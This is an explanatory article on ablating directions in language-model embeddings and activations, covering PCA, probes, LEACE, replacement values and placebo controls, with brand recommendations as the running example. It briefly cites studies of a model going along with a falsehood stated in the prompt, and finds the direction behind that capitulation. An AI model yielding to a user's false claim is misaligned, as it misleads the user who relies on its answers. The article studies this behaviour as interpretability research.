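# Embedding ablation in language models and the placebo controls it needs

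## What is an embedding ablation, and what is it used to find out?

Embedding ablation is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. It tests which parts of a language model's internal representation an output depends on. A language model converts text into vectors (long lists of numbers) and computes its answer from them. The researcher removes one part of those vectors, continues the computation, and measures which outputs change and by how much. Removing almost anything from a model can change its output, so a change proves little without control experiments.

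Brand recommendations are a convenient recurring example. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, put short questions about 42 product categories to 102 models. The most common answer was Nike when the question was to name a running shoe brand, and Brooks when it was to recommend one. Parikh then scored brands at successive stages of training in three openly released pipelines, and found that the preference moved mainly during preference optimization, the stage at which a model learns which of two answers is better. This doesn't show which part of the vectors inside the finished model the answer "Brooks" depends on. That part might represent running, giving advice, small specialist firms, or Brooks itself.

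Some evidence suggests that the name itself affects which brand a model recommends. In one experiment in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models chose among ten skincare products that differed only in brand name, one real and nine invented. They recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. The name must have caused this preference, but the experiment does not show where in the model that preference arises.

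### From prompt to probability

When a language model is given the prompt "Can you recommend a running shoe brand? Reply with the name only.", its software first splits the text into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer word is several. Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model that Davide and Collovà (2026) studied in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, has a vocabulary of 51,200 tokens. Some tokens in such a vocabulary are brand-name tokens, which are the name of a company or product, or the start of one.

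The model then turns each token into a vector by looking up the token's row in an embedding matrix, which has one row for every vocabulary item. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes this matrix as a simple look-up table. In Minerva, each row has 4,096 numbers. The row for "running" is the same whether the next word is "shoe" or "costs", because the model has not yet taken the neighbouring words into account.

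This input embedding is also the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP) transforms what is at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum, which in slightly shortened notation is

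$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the input embedding and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer $k$ add. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) No layer overwrites the stream; it can only add to it, or cancel something by adding the opposite. For ablation this has an awkward consequence. Anything removed from $h_0$ can come back at layer 12, if a block there happens to write it again.

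After the last layer the model has to choose the next token, and it works from the vector at the final position. The unembedding is the matrix that turns this vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The score is the token's logit, and a function called the softmax converts logits into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}},$$

with $z_t$ the logit of token $t$ and the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Adding 5 to every logit changes no probability at all, so only differences between logits carry information, and Davide and Collovà build their measurements from such differences for this reason. If the logit for "Brooks" is 1 above the logit for "Nike", "Brooks" is $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as probable. An ablation that lowers the "Brooks" logit by 2 and leaves "Nike" alone reverses the ratio, and "Nike" becomes the likelier answer by the same factor.

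Measuring these probabilities is better than recording the single brand a model outputs. Models normally choose the next token at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can produce different brands on different runs, as Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*. They advise treating a recommendation as a probability distribution. If one answer before an ablation differs from one answer after it, the difference may come only from random sampling. Parikh's scoring avoids this sampling by adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in a brand's name and combining the common spellings.

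### Three things called an embedding

The word "embedding" is confusing here because people use it for the rows of the look-up table, the vectors inside a running model, and the output of a different kind of model.

Removing a direction from the input token embeddings tests whether an output depends on information the tokens carry before the model adds context. If the output doesn't change, that is weak evidence that it doesn't depend on this information, since later layers can write the same information back. *The Pain Axis* (2026), which studies how models represent harm to themselves, avoids this problem by removing its direction from the embedding matrix and from every later matrix that writes to the residual stream.

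Internal activations are the vectors of the residual stream partway through the computation. By then attention has mixed in the context, so the vector at "running" can reflect that the sentence is about shoes and asks for advice. Ablating a direction at one layer tests whether the output depends on it at that depth, while ablating it at all layers tests whether the output depends on it anywhere. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removes its direction at three points in every layer. Ablating internal activations is usually the way to answer the question about Brooks.

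A separate embedding model produces whole-text embeddings by turning an entire sentence or document into one vector, so that software can search or compare texts. *ctELM* (2026), a study of clinical-trial records, uses both an embedding model and a chat model, and gives the embedding model and the chat model's token embedding layer separate symbols. Because an embedding model writes no answer, ablating its vectors can show only how the loss affects a program that uses them, such as a classifier or a search ranker.

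Zhao (2025) gives an example in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, using 636 short sentences, each scored from −5 to 5 for the state of mind it expressed. A linear regression on one embedding model's vectors explained 79% of the variation in the scores. After Zhao removed the direction most closely tied to the score, a new regression explained 50%. In the same test on the residual stream of a chat model, the figure fell from 78% to 27%. Both tests measured how well a regression fit the scores, and neither used text written by the chat model. The results show where the information is in those vectors, but not whether any generated sentence depends on it.

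### Reading information out, and showing that the model uses it

A direction is a vector of length one in embedding space that a researcher thinks may carry some information. Every other vector contains some amount of that direction, which may be zero or negative. Removing the direction means subtracting that amount and leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. Minerva's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so removing one direction leaves the other 4,095 dimensions unchanged. The researcher may choose a principal component (one of the mutually perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most), or get a direction from a probe or by comparing two sets of prompts.

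A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's vectors to predict some property of the text. For the running shoes, the property might be whether the prompt asks for a recommendation or just for a name. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the vectors, but not that the model uses it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a readable representation may be epiphenomenal, meaning that it is present in the activations but has no influence on the output.

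*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) examined BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Elazar and colleagues then removed this information by training a classifier, deleting the directions it used, and repeating until no new classifier did better than guessing. Word prediction accuracy barely changed, going from 94.0% to 94.2%. A probe could read coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) about as well, with 92% accuracy, but removing it reduced word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Across the six properties in the study, how well a probe could read a property did not predict how much removing it reduced word prediction accuracy.

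Davide and Collovà found a similar gap in Minerva. They collected 25 cases in which the model went along with a falsehood in the prompt although the correct answer still ranked high in a read-out of its middle layers. A probe trained on 640 prompts recognised truth with 77% accuracy, but removing its direction corrected none of the answers. Removing the direction tied to the false token corrected 11 of the 25. The layers also differed, since the probe read layer 10 and the successful ablation acted on layers 19 to 29, so the comparison doesn't show exactly why one removal worked. It does show that removing a direction from which a probe can read truth won't necessarily correct the model's answers.

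### Necessity and sufficiency

An ablation tests whether a direction is necessary for an output by removing the direction and checking whether the output changes. The opposite experiment, usually called steering, tests whether the direction is sufficient by adding it to vectors that lack it and checking whether the output appears. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) applies both to a model's choice of output language. It adds a "language" direction to switch the output from one language to another, and removes the direction to learn whether the model needs it to settle on a language at all.

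*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports the results of both adding and removing a direction that separates two ways Llama 3.3 70B responds. Adding it raised the rate of one response from 0% to 86%, and removing it cut that response's natural rate by more than half. A strong result from one test does not guarantee a strong result from the other. Adding enough of a "Brooks" direction may well make the model say "Brooks" in answer to almost any question, but this would not show that its ordinary recommendation came about that way.

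A behaviour can also depend only partly on a direction. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), removing the direction left at least half of the effect in place, so the paper claims only that the behaviour "runs through" the direction, with something else contributing.

Removing a direction does not necessarily remove the information it carries. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, removed a probe's direction from a small model trained to track the nesting of brackets. The model lost close to a third of its accuracy on the task, but a new probe, trained on the vectors after the removal, still read the nesting depth perfectly. The information had been present in more than one form, and the ablation had deleted one of them. The drop in accuracy showed that the model was fragile to the loss of that direction, but a single removal did not show whether the model needed the information.

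### Why the result needs a placebo

Suppose that removing a direction thought to represent "specialist brand" lowers the probability of "Brooks" from 60% to 35% (invented figures). The model may have been using that direction to predict "Brooks". Or removing any direction may disturb the computation enough to lower the probability of the leading answer.

General damage of this kind can be large. For one grammatical property, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 directions, nearly all of BERT's 768 dimensions, and word prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 7%. Deleting 738 random directions instead lowered it to 12%, so most of the drop had nothing to do with grammar. Deleting a single direction removes much less, but small interventions aren't automatically harmless. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports a steering experiment in which adding one random direction, at fairly high strength,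 lowered the rate of the outcome under study by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering.

Drug trials face the same problem. Patients who take a sugar pill often improve, so researchers credit a drug only with the improvement beyond what the pill brings. The equivalent here is a placebo ablation, of which there are two kinds. A random placebo removes a direction drawn at random, to measure the effect of any removal of that kind. A targeted placebo removes a real, structured direction that is built and scaled like the target but should not matter if the hypothesis is right. For the "specialist brand" hypothesis, it might be a direction that distinguishes laptops from airlines.

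Davide and Collovà ran both controls in Minerva on 25 cases. Removing the false token's direction (the target ablation) corrected 11 answers, while removing a random direction or an unrelated token's direction corrected none. Even with so few cases, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.001$). It rules out the idea that removing any direction, or any token's direction, would have corrected the answers.

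These controls have no standard names. The random placebo is called "control experiments with random directions" in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), "matched random controls" in *Steering the Language Axis*, and a "direction-specificity control" in *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026). Targeted placebos are named after what they remove, such as an unrelated token, a rival concept, or, in *The Pain Axis*, fear and negative emotion. The permuted-label control, which Zhao used, falls between the two kinds. It shuffles the labels, fits a direction to them by the usual procedure, and removes that direction, which is made the same way as the target direction but has no meaning. Searching for the word "placebo" can also mislead, because in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) it refers to a second round of training, on correct medical advice instead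 of harmful advice, and doesn't involve a direction.

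## How is the direction to be removed chosen?

A researcher can look for a direction using the vectors alone or with labelled examples. Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels and suits someone who doesn't yet know what to look for. Labelled methods suit someone who already has a property in mind, such as "specialist brand", and can collect examples with and without it.

### Principal component analysis, step by step

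The researcher first chooses $n$ vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each with $d$ numbers, then computes their mean $\mu$ and subtracts it from every vector. The next step is to form the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \mu)(x_i - \mu)^\top,$$

which has $d$ rows and $d$ columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries give the covariance of each pair of coordinates. The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions $u_j$ that it stretches without turning:

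$$C u_j = \lambda_j u_j.$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the vectors along $u_j$. Dividing it by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives that component's share of the variance, and the component with the largest share comes first.

The four vectors (12, 1), (11, 2), (8, −1) and (9, −2) have mean (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). The covariance matrix has 2.5 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere. Its first eigenvector is (0.71, 0.71), with variance 4.5, and its second is (0.71, −0.71), with variance 0.5. The first component therefore accounts for 90% of the variance.

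Without the subtraction, the first direction would instead be (1.00, 0.02), which is nearly the direction of the mean and shows almost nothing about how the four vectors differ.

The number of vectors also limits how many components PCA can find. After mean subtraction, $n$ vectors can vary along at most $n-1$ directions, so 200 brand-name tokens in a model with 4,096 dimensions yield at most 199 components. PCA on those tokens cannot find a direction outside the space those components span.

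### Different vectors, different components

PCA on the input token embeddings of a whole vocabulary finds how tokens differ in general, and brand names account for a tiny part of that variation. PCA on brand-name tokens alone finds how brands differ from each other, perhaps by industry or language of origin. PCA on internal activations from a set of prompts finds how those prompts differ at the chosen layer. Each analysis produces a "first component", but there is no reason to expect the three components to be the same.

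In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) computed components of word vectors over an entire vocabulary, whereas an earlier method had computed the first component from the sentences of one dataset. They pointed out that the first component of a dataset of headlines may encode what news articles have in common, and that of a dataset of tweets may encode what tweets have in common.

For internal activations, the direction also depends on which tokens it is fitted on. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) fitted directions for empathy in three chat models, once on the text the model was reading and once on its response tokens. The cosine between the direction for recognising feelings and the response direction was only 0.13 to 0.20 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular directions).

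A researcher can also average the vectors first, so that irrelevant variation cancels out. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a model counts the characters in a line of text, which it needs to do to break the line in the right place. The study averaged the internal activations for each character count and ran PCA on the averages. Removing the top components at one early layer had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. The study compared this with removing a random subspace of the same dimension.

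PCA can fail on paired prompts because it subtracts the mean. Suppose that one prompt in each pair has the property and the other does not, and that the researcher runs PCA on the differences between their vectors. If the property shifts every vector by the same amount, all the differences are identical, and subtracting the mean removes the shift the researcher was looking for. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out that this leaves no variance, so the first component is undefined. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) gives a procedure that randomly flips the sign of each difference before the PCA. The flipped differences average out to about zero, so the common shift survives as variance. Another variant, in the software package *EasySteer* (2025), subtracts each pair's own midpoint, which has the same result.

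### What the leading components carry

Mu and Viswanath examined several sets of word vectors that predate large language models, including word2vec and GloVe. The vectors in each set shared a mean that was between a sixth and a half as long as an average word vector. After they subtracted it, a word's position along the first two principal components tracked how common the word was. They proposed deleting the mean and about the top $d/100$ components, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, or about three components for 300-dimensional vectors. With word2vec and GloVe, similarity scores between words then agreed better with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) explains that this helps because word frequency arguably has nothing to do with meaning, and so distorts comparisons of meaning.

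Frequency plays a similar role in language models. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) ran PCA on the unembedding matrices of models such as GPT-2 and GPT-J, and found that only a few components correlated strongly with each token's average output probability. "Nike" is probably a more common token than "Brooks" in most training text, so removing a frequency component could change their relative probabilities without removing any information about shoes.

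Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, found a related pattern in the whole-text embeddings of eight embedders (embedding models adapted from language models). They multiplied each text's vector by the original model's unembedding to see which tokens scored highest. For "What diseases are parrots prone to?", an embedder's top tokens included "disease" and "birds". The same test on the original models gave mostly words like "and" and "the".

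To find out what the adaptation had changed, Nie and colleagues computed the main directions of the original models' vectors for 10,000 Wikipedia texts. The average change was concentrated along the first direction. The vectors' component along it fell substantially in four of the embedders and rose slightly in one. When they manually shifted the original vectors along that direction, meaningful tokens ranked highest. This supports their hypothesis that the original vectors already matched the key tokens, but that the component along the first direction had hidden the match.

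Nie and colleagues' experiment moved every text by the same amount instead of subtracting each text's own amount of the direction, so it isn't quite an ablation. Their formulas also don't subtract the mean, so their "first component" may largely be the shared mean. Adjusting this component did not make the original models as good at embedding as the adapted ones.

When a collection mixes languages or sources, these can dominate the first component instead. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, embedded summaries of Swiss court decisions that exist in both German and French. The first component of the whole-text embeddings separated the two languages almost exactly, so a search for the French counterpart of a German summary tended to return other German summaries. With an embedding model called E5-base, the right counterpart came first in 18% of searches. This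 rose to 75% after they erased the language with LEACE, a method that uses labels and is described below. Across their datasets of matched documents, erasure helped more where the first component had a larger share of the variance ($r = 0.79$). This fits the idea that the first component was usually the language or the source, though its share of the variance alone can't prove it in each case.

The first component can also mainly capture a feature that a researcher has varied on purpose. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) wanted to estimate how one feature of a text affects its readers. They took 300 texts from each of three datasets and had language models respond to each text 25 times, steering a chosen feature more strongly each time. They then compared responses from the top and bottom fifths of measured intensity. A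 classifier could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly from whole-text embeddings. The first component held most of the removable information about this difference, and the other components contributed very little. This information was more concentrated for features that responded well to steering, but the correlation was moderate ($r = 0.463$).

The design made this result likely. Both groups contained the same starting texts, and the design left out the middle of the range, so the steered feature was bound to be one of the largest differences in the data. A brand preference that nobody has amplified will probably stand out less clearly among ordinary prompts.

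### Variance, meaning and stability

A direction that explains a large share of the variance does not necessarily have a large influence on the output. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that had to answer two yes-or-no questions about its input, one easy and one hard. Both answers mattered equally to its task, and the network computed each from the same layer in the same way. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one only about 5%. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that how common a feature is and when the network learns it can also affect how much variance it explains. A researcher who removes only the first few components may therefore miss a direction on which the answer depends, or remove a high-variance component that later layers do not use.

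A component also may not correspond to any single concept, because PCA chooses perpendicular directions that capture the most variance, and concepts may not line up with them. One component may mix industry, word length and country of origin. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* gives an illustrative case in which the first component is nearly perpendicular to the direction along which the behaviour varies. A name based on the five brands at one end of a component is therefore a guess that needs to be tested by ablation.

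The sign of a component is arbitrary, because if $u$ solves the eigenvector equation, so does $-u$. *EasySteer* chooses the sign that gives the positive examples a higher average score. This choice doesn't affect removal, since the part to subtract, $(x \cdot u)\,u$, is the same for both signs, but it determines whether steering increases or decreases the property.

PCA cannot reliably separate components with nearly equal variance. If two eigenvalues are exactly equal, every direction in the plane of their components is an equally good solution. When they are only close, sampling error can hide the difference. For roughly normal data, the sampling error of an eigenvalue is about $\lambda\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 10% of its value for 200 vectors. Components with variances of 5.0 and 4.8 are then indistinguishable, and another sample of brands may produce two mixtures of them. Researchers can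 check for this by running PCA on random halves of the data and comparing the results. If the two components rotate but their plane stays in place, the researcher should remove the whole plane.

### Directions from labelled examples

The simplest method that uses labelled examples is to take the difference of the group means, $\Delta\mu = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$, and scale it to length one. For "specialist brand", $\mu^{+}$ might be the mean activation over prompts about specialist firms, and $\mu^{-}$ the mean over prompts about general ones. The method assumes that the property shifts activations in one consistent direction, and that the two groups differ in nothing else on average. If the specialist prompts are also longer, the direction will partly represent length.

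Researchers can apply the same idea to input token embeddings or older word vectors by building an axis from opposed word pairs. They subtract the vector for "cheap" from the vector for "premium", and "ordinary" from "exclusive", then average the differences. This assumes that every pair expresses the same contrast and that the pairs' other differences cancel out. Differences in word frequency may not cancel if the words on one side are usually rarer, and an axis for luxury may also correlate with other properties, such as age or country. Fan and colleagues note that early work on bias in word vectors removed a "bias direction", and that later studies could still recover the bias from what remained.

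A trained classifier gives a third kind of direction, the one its score depends on. The difference from the group means is easiest to see in Fisher's linear discriminant, which has an exact formula:

$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the groups. As *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains, the formula adjusts the mean difference for this covariance, because a direction along which each group varies widely separates the groups poorly. Suppose that two groups differ by (1, 1), and that the variance within each group is 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The discriminant is then proportional to (0.11, 1), so it almost ignores the first coordinate.

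The discriminant direction is therefore poor for removing the property, even though it is good for reading it. Deleting it leaves a difference of (0.88, −0.10) between the group means, which a new classifier can use. Elazar and colleagues dealt with this problem in their BERT experiments by repeating the deletion, which removed many more directions. Deleting the mean-difference direction leaves no difference between the group means.

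Linear erasure combines the two directions. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which *LEACE* (2023) introduced, makes the smallest average change to the vectors that leaves no linear correlation with the label. For two groups, its formula reduces to

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot (x - \mu)}{w \cdot \Delta\mu}\,\Delta\mu, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

with $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ the mean and covariance of all the vectors together. It measures how much of the property a vector has along the discriminant direction, and then subtracts that amount along the mean difference. Afterwards no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than it would by ignoring the vectors.

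LEACE assumes that the labels are right and that the information is linear. A more flexible classifier might still recover the information after erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also points out that erasure over a whole dataset need not hold within each part of it. For example, specialist and general brands could have equal means overall but different means among running shoes, if an opposite difference among laptops balances it out.

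Fan and colleagues compared LEACE with removing the first component, using pairs of US Supreme Court case summaries, one from Wikipedia and one from the legal database LexisNexis. The table gives the share of searches in which the matching summary ranked first.

| Embedding model | No removal | First component removed | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-small | 17.6% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| MiniLM | 23.1% | 23.1% | 31.3% |

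Removing the first component worked as well as LEACE for E5-small, presumably because that component was the source, but it had no effect for MiniLM. Using labels to choose the direction, as LEACE does, thus protects against removing the wrong one.

Fan and colleagues also fitted both methods on one collection and applied them to other legal search tasks. In one task, removing the first component lowered MiniLM's retrieval score from 0.864 to 0.012, whereas the score after LEACE was 0.865. It is hard to see how losing one of 384 dimensions could almost completely destroy a search, so the result needs an independent check before anyone treats it as a general property of removing components.

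### Fitting and testing on separate data

With 300 labelled prompts and 4,096 dimensions, there are so many dimensions that a linear classifier can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the researcher assigned the labels by tossing a coin. High accuracy on the examples used for fitting is therefore no evidence that a direction represents the property. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* notes that, with too few examples, a trained logistic classifier also drifts away from the discriminant, towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two groups of training examples.

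Testing an ablation on the same prompts used to compute the direction makes the result harder to interpret. The direction will contain accidents of those prompts, such as a word that happens to appear mostly in one group, and removing it may change the answers for that reason. PCA has this problem too, even though it uses no labels, because components computed from the test prompts are by construction the ways in which those prompts differ.

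The remedy is to fit the direction on one set of prompts and measure the ablation on another. Feldman and colleagues used a version of this, called cross-fitting, in their main method for removing a feature from embeddings. They divided the texts into parts and corrected each part with a model fitted on the others, so every text could be used for both fitting and measurement.

For brands, the fitting and test prompts need to differ in more than wording. If "Brooks" and "marathon" occur in both sets, the direction may still represent marathons rather than specialist brands. A stricter design would fit the "specialist brand" direction on prompts about coffee, luggage and cameras, and test it on prompts about running shoes. A researcher who tries several layers or components and keeps the best one should also choose it using the fitting data, because picking the largest of many effects on the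 test prompts would exaggerate the effect.

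## How does removing a direction change the output?

Once a researcher has chosen a direction $v$ of length one, removing it from a vector $h$ takes a single subtraction:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v.$$

The dot product $h\cdot v$ is the amount of the direction $v$ in the vector $h$. After the removal, that amount is zero, because $h'\cdot v = h\cdot v - (h\cdot v)(v\cdot v) = 0$ when $v$ has length one. If the researcher forgets to scale $v$ and it has length two, the formula subtracts four times the right amount.

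Suppose $h = (4, 1, 2)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Then $h\cdot v = 3.2$, so removing $v$ from $h$ subtracts $3.2v = (1.92, 2.56, 0)$ and leaves $(2.08, -1.56, 2)$. The second coordinate has changed sign, so removing a direction is not the same as setting some coordinates to zero.

### Centred, partial and multiple removal

The centred version removes only the vector's deviation from the mean $\mu$ of some collection of vectors:

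$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

Centred removal leaves every vector with the same amount of the direction, $\mu\cdot v$, instead of zero. If $\mu\cdot v$ is 2.6 in the example, it subtracts 0.6, whereas the plain formula subtracts 3.2. Centred removal suits principal components, which describe how vectors deviate from their mean. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses it in one of its tests.

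The result of centred removal depends on which vectors go into the mean. If every prompt in the collection asks for a running shoe brand, $\mu$ includes whatever those prompts have in common, and centred removal leaves that in place. The researcher needs a mean over a wider range of requests to find out whether "specialist brand" matters at all.

Partial removal adds a strength factor $\alpha$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

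With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, with $\alpha = 0.5$ half of the direction remains, and with $\alpha = 1$ all of it is removed. With $\alpha = 2$ the vector contains as much of the direction as before but with the opposite sign, which is not removal in the ordinary sense. Papers differ on the convention. Li and Janson use $\alpha$ for the share that stays, so $\alpha = 0$ is complete ablation in their notation.

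For several directions, the researcher puts them in the columns of a matrix $V$ and computes

$$h' = h - V V^\top h.$$

This works only if the columns have length one and are mutually perpendicular. The components from a single PCA do, but a "specialist brand" direction and a "running" direction from two sets of labelled prompts will usually overlap. Removing overlapping directions one after the other can leave some of the first direction in the vector. For example, if $h = (0, 1)$, $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.8, 0.6)$, removing $a$ from $h$ changes nothing, because $h$ contains none of $a$. Removing $b$ then gives $(-0.48, 0.64)$, which contains some of $a$. The remedy is to compute perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space, for instance by a QR decomposition, and to project with those.

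### What takes the place of the removed part

After any of these operations the vector still has some amount of the direction, even if that amount is zero. Full removal is therefore really a replacement of $h\cdot v$ by another number $c$:

$$h' = h + (c - h\cdot v)\,v.$$

Zero ablation sets $c = 0$, and mean ablation sets $c = \mu\cdot v$. Resample ablation takes $c$ from another random input. Counterfactual ablation takes $c$ from a matched input that differs only in the relevant respect, such as the same prompt about laptops instead of running shoes.

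Li and Janson argue that the choice of replacement value matters because a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also "spoof" later layers by supplying false information. Suppose that $h\cdot v$ lies between 2 and 4 for every ordinary prompt. Zero is then outside the range the later layers received in training, and their response to it may depend little on the loss of the original value.

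Their proposal, optimal ablation, is to use the constant that does the least damage:

$$c^{*} = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{X}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M_c(X),\, M(X)\big).$$

$M(X)$ is the original model's output on $X$, $M_c(X)$ is its output with the replacement, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. Li and Janson search for the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

No replacement that is independent of the current input can have a lower expected loss than $c^{*}$. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from the constants it might produce, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. If zero or the mean causes a larger loss than $c^{*}$, Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing, because $c^{*}$ carries no more information about the input than they do.

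*Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* tests optimal ablation on GPT-2-small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". It ablates attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was only 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. Optimal ablation also ranked the components most similarly to counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. These results suggest that spoofing caused most of the loss measured with the older methods.

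These figures are for whole heads and blocks, whose outputs have many dimensions, and may not apply to a single direction. The optimised constant can also hide the model's dependence on a direction. If the model answers "Brooks" to nearly every test prompt, the least damaging constant will be one that keeps "Brooks" as the top answer, and a direction that matters will appear unimportant. The test prompts therefore need different answers.

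In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found less benefit from optimised constants. They used several replacement methods to find circuits, small sets of components that are enough to perform a task, and scored how far each circuit's behaviour was from the full model's (zero is best). For GPT-2 on the same kind of sentence, the score was 0.30 with optimised constants, 0.29 with means and 0.03 with counterfactual values, while random circuits scored 0.75. The comparison favoured counterfactual values because the scoring also used them. To save computation, Mueller and colleagues also learned the constants separately from the circuit, whereas Li and Janson learn both together.

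For a brand experiment, it is reasonable to first set the component along the direction to its mean, then repeat the ablation with zero. If "Brooks" loses most of its probability with zero but hardly any with the mean, a likely cause of the drop is that zero is an unusual value for that component.

### The direct effect on a token's score

A token's logit is the dot product of the final vector with that token's row $w$ in the unembedding. Models normalise the final vector first, but suppose for now that this rescaling stays fixed. If the researcher removes $v$ from the final vector, the logit changes by

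$$w\cdot h' - w\cdot h = -(h\cdot v)(w\cdot v).$$

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, gives the general rule that any change $\delta$ to the final vector changes the logits by exactly $W\delta$, where $W$ is the unembedding. Removing a direction therefore subtracts from each token's logit the product of the final vector's component along that direction and the component of the token's row of $W$ along it. The logit falls if the two components have the same sign, rises if they have opposite signs, and stays the same if either is zero.

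Suppose the row for a brand is (1, 0.5, 0) and the row for a generic word is (0.5, −0.5, 1). Before the removal, the brand's logit is 4.5 and the generic word's is 3.5. Removing the direction lowers the brand's logit by 3.2, to 1.3, because its row has $w\cdot v = 1$, and raises the generic word's logit by 0.32, to 3.82, because its row has $w\cdot v = -0.1$. If these are the only two answers, the brand's probability falls from 0.73 to about 0.07.

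The other replacements produce much smaller changes with the same vector and the same direction:

| Amount of $v$ that remains | Brand logit | Generic logit | Brand's two-way probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (no removal) | 4.50 | 3.50 | 0.73 |
| 2.6 (the mean) | 3.90 | 3.56 | 0.58 |
| 1.6 (half) | 2.90 | 3.66 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 1.30 | 3.82 | 0.07 |

A report that a researcher "removed the direction" could refer to the second row or the last one.

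For two tokens, the useful quantity is the change in the difference between their logits,

$$-(h\cdot v)\,\big((w_{\text{brand}} - w_{\text{generic}})\cdot v\big),$$

which is −3.52 here.

### What normalisation changes

Before the unembedding, many current models divide the final vector by its root-mean-square size (RMSNorm). They also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, which one can absorb into $w$. Removing a direction shortens the vector, so the divisor shrinks and every logit grows in proportion.

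In the example, the divisor is $\sqrt{21/3} \approx 2.65$ before the removal and 1.89 after it. With normalisation included, the brand's two-way probability starts at 0.59. The removal lowers it to 0.28 with the old divisor and to 0.21 with the new one. Switching to the new divisor multiplies every logit by 1.40, which widens all the gaps between logits but can't change which token leads. It also changes logits that the removal doesn't affect directly. For example, the logit of a token with row (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to $v$, rises from 0.76 to 1.06.

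In a real model, the size of this effect depends on the direction's share of the vector's squared length, which is 49% in the example. Removing a direction with a 1% share would raise the logits by only 0.5%, so the fixed-normalisation formula would be accurate enough. The formula could be inaccurate for plain removal of a direction close to the shared mean, because such a direction can hold a large share of the squared length. Centred removal mostly avoids this problem.

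Blocks inside the model normalise their inputs too, so a large removal also rescales what every later block receives. In seven models, Guda found that the length of the residual stream vectors had a standard deviation across prompts of only 2% to 4% of the average length. The removal in the example shortens the vector by 28%. Stretching it back to its old length enlarges the parts that the researcher meant to leave alone, so it doesn't solve the problem.

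### Effects through later layers

When the removal happens partway through the model, the later blocks receive $h'$ instead of $h$ and may write something different. If the researcher removes $v$ after layer $\ell$ at the final position, and the final normalisation is again fixed, the total change in a token's logit is

$$\Delta z = -(h_\ell\cdot v)(w\cdot v) \;+\; \sum_{k>\ell} w\cdot(\Delta a_k + \Delta m_k),$$

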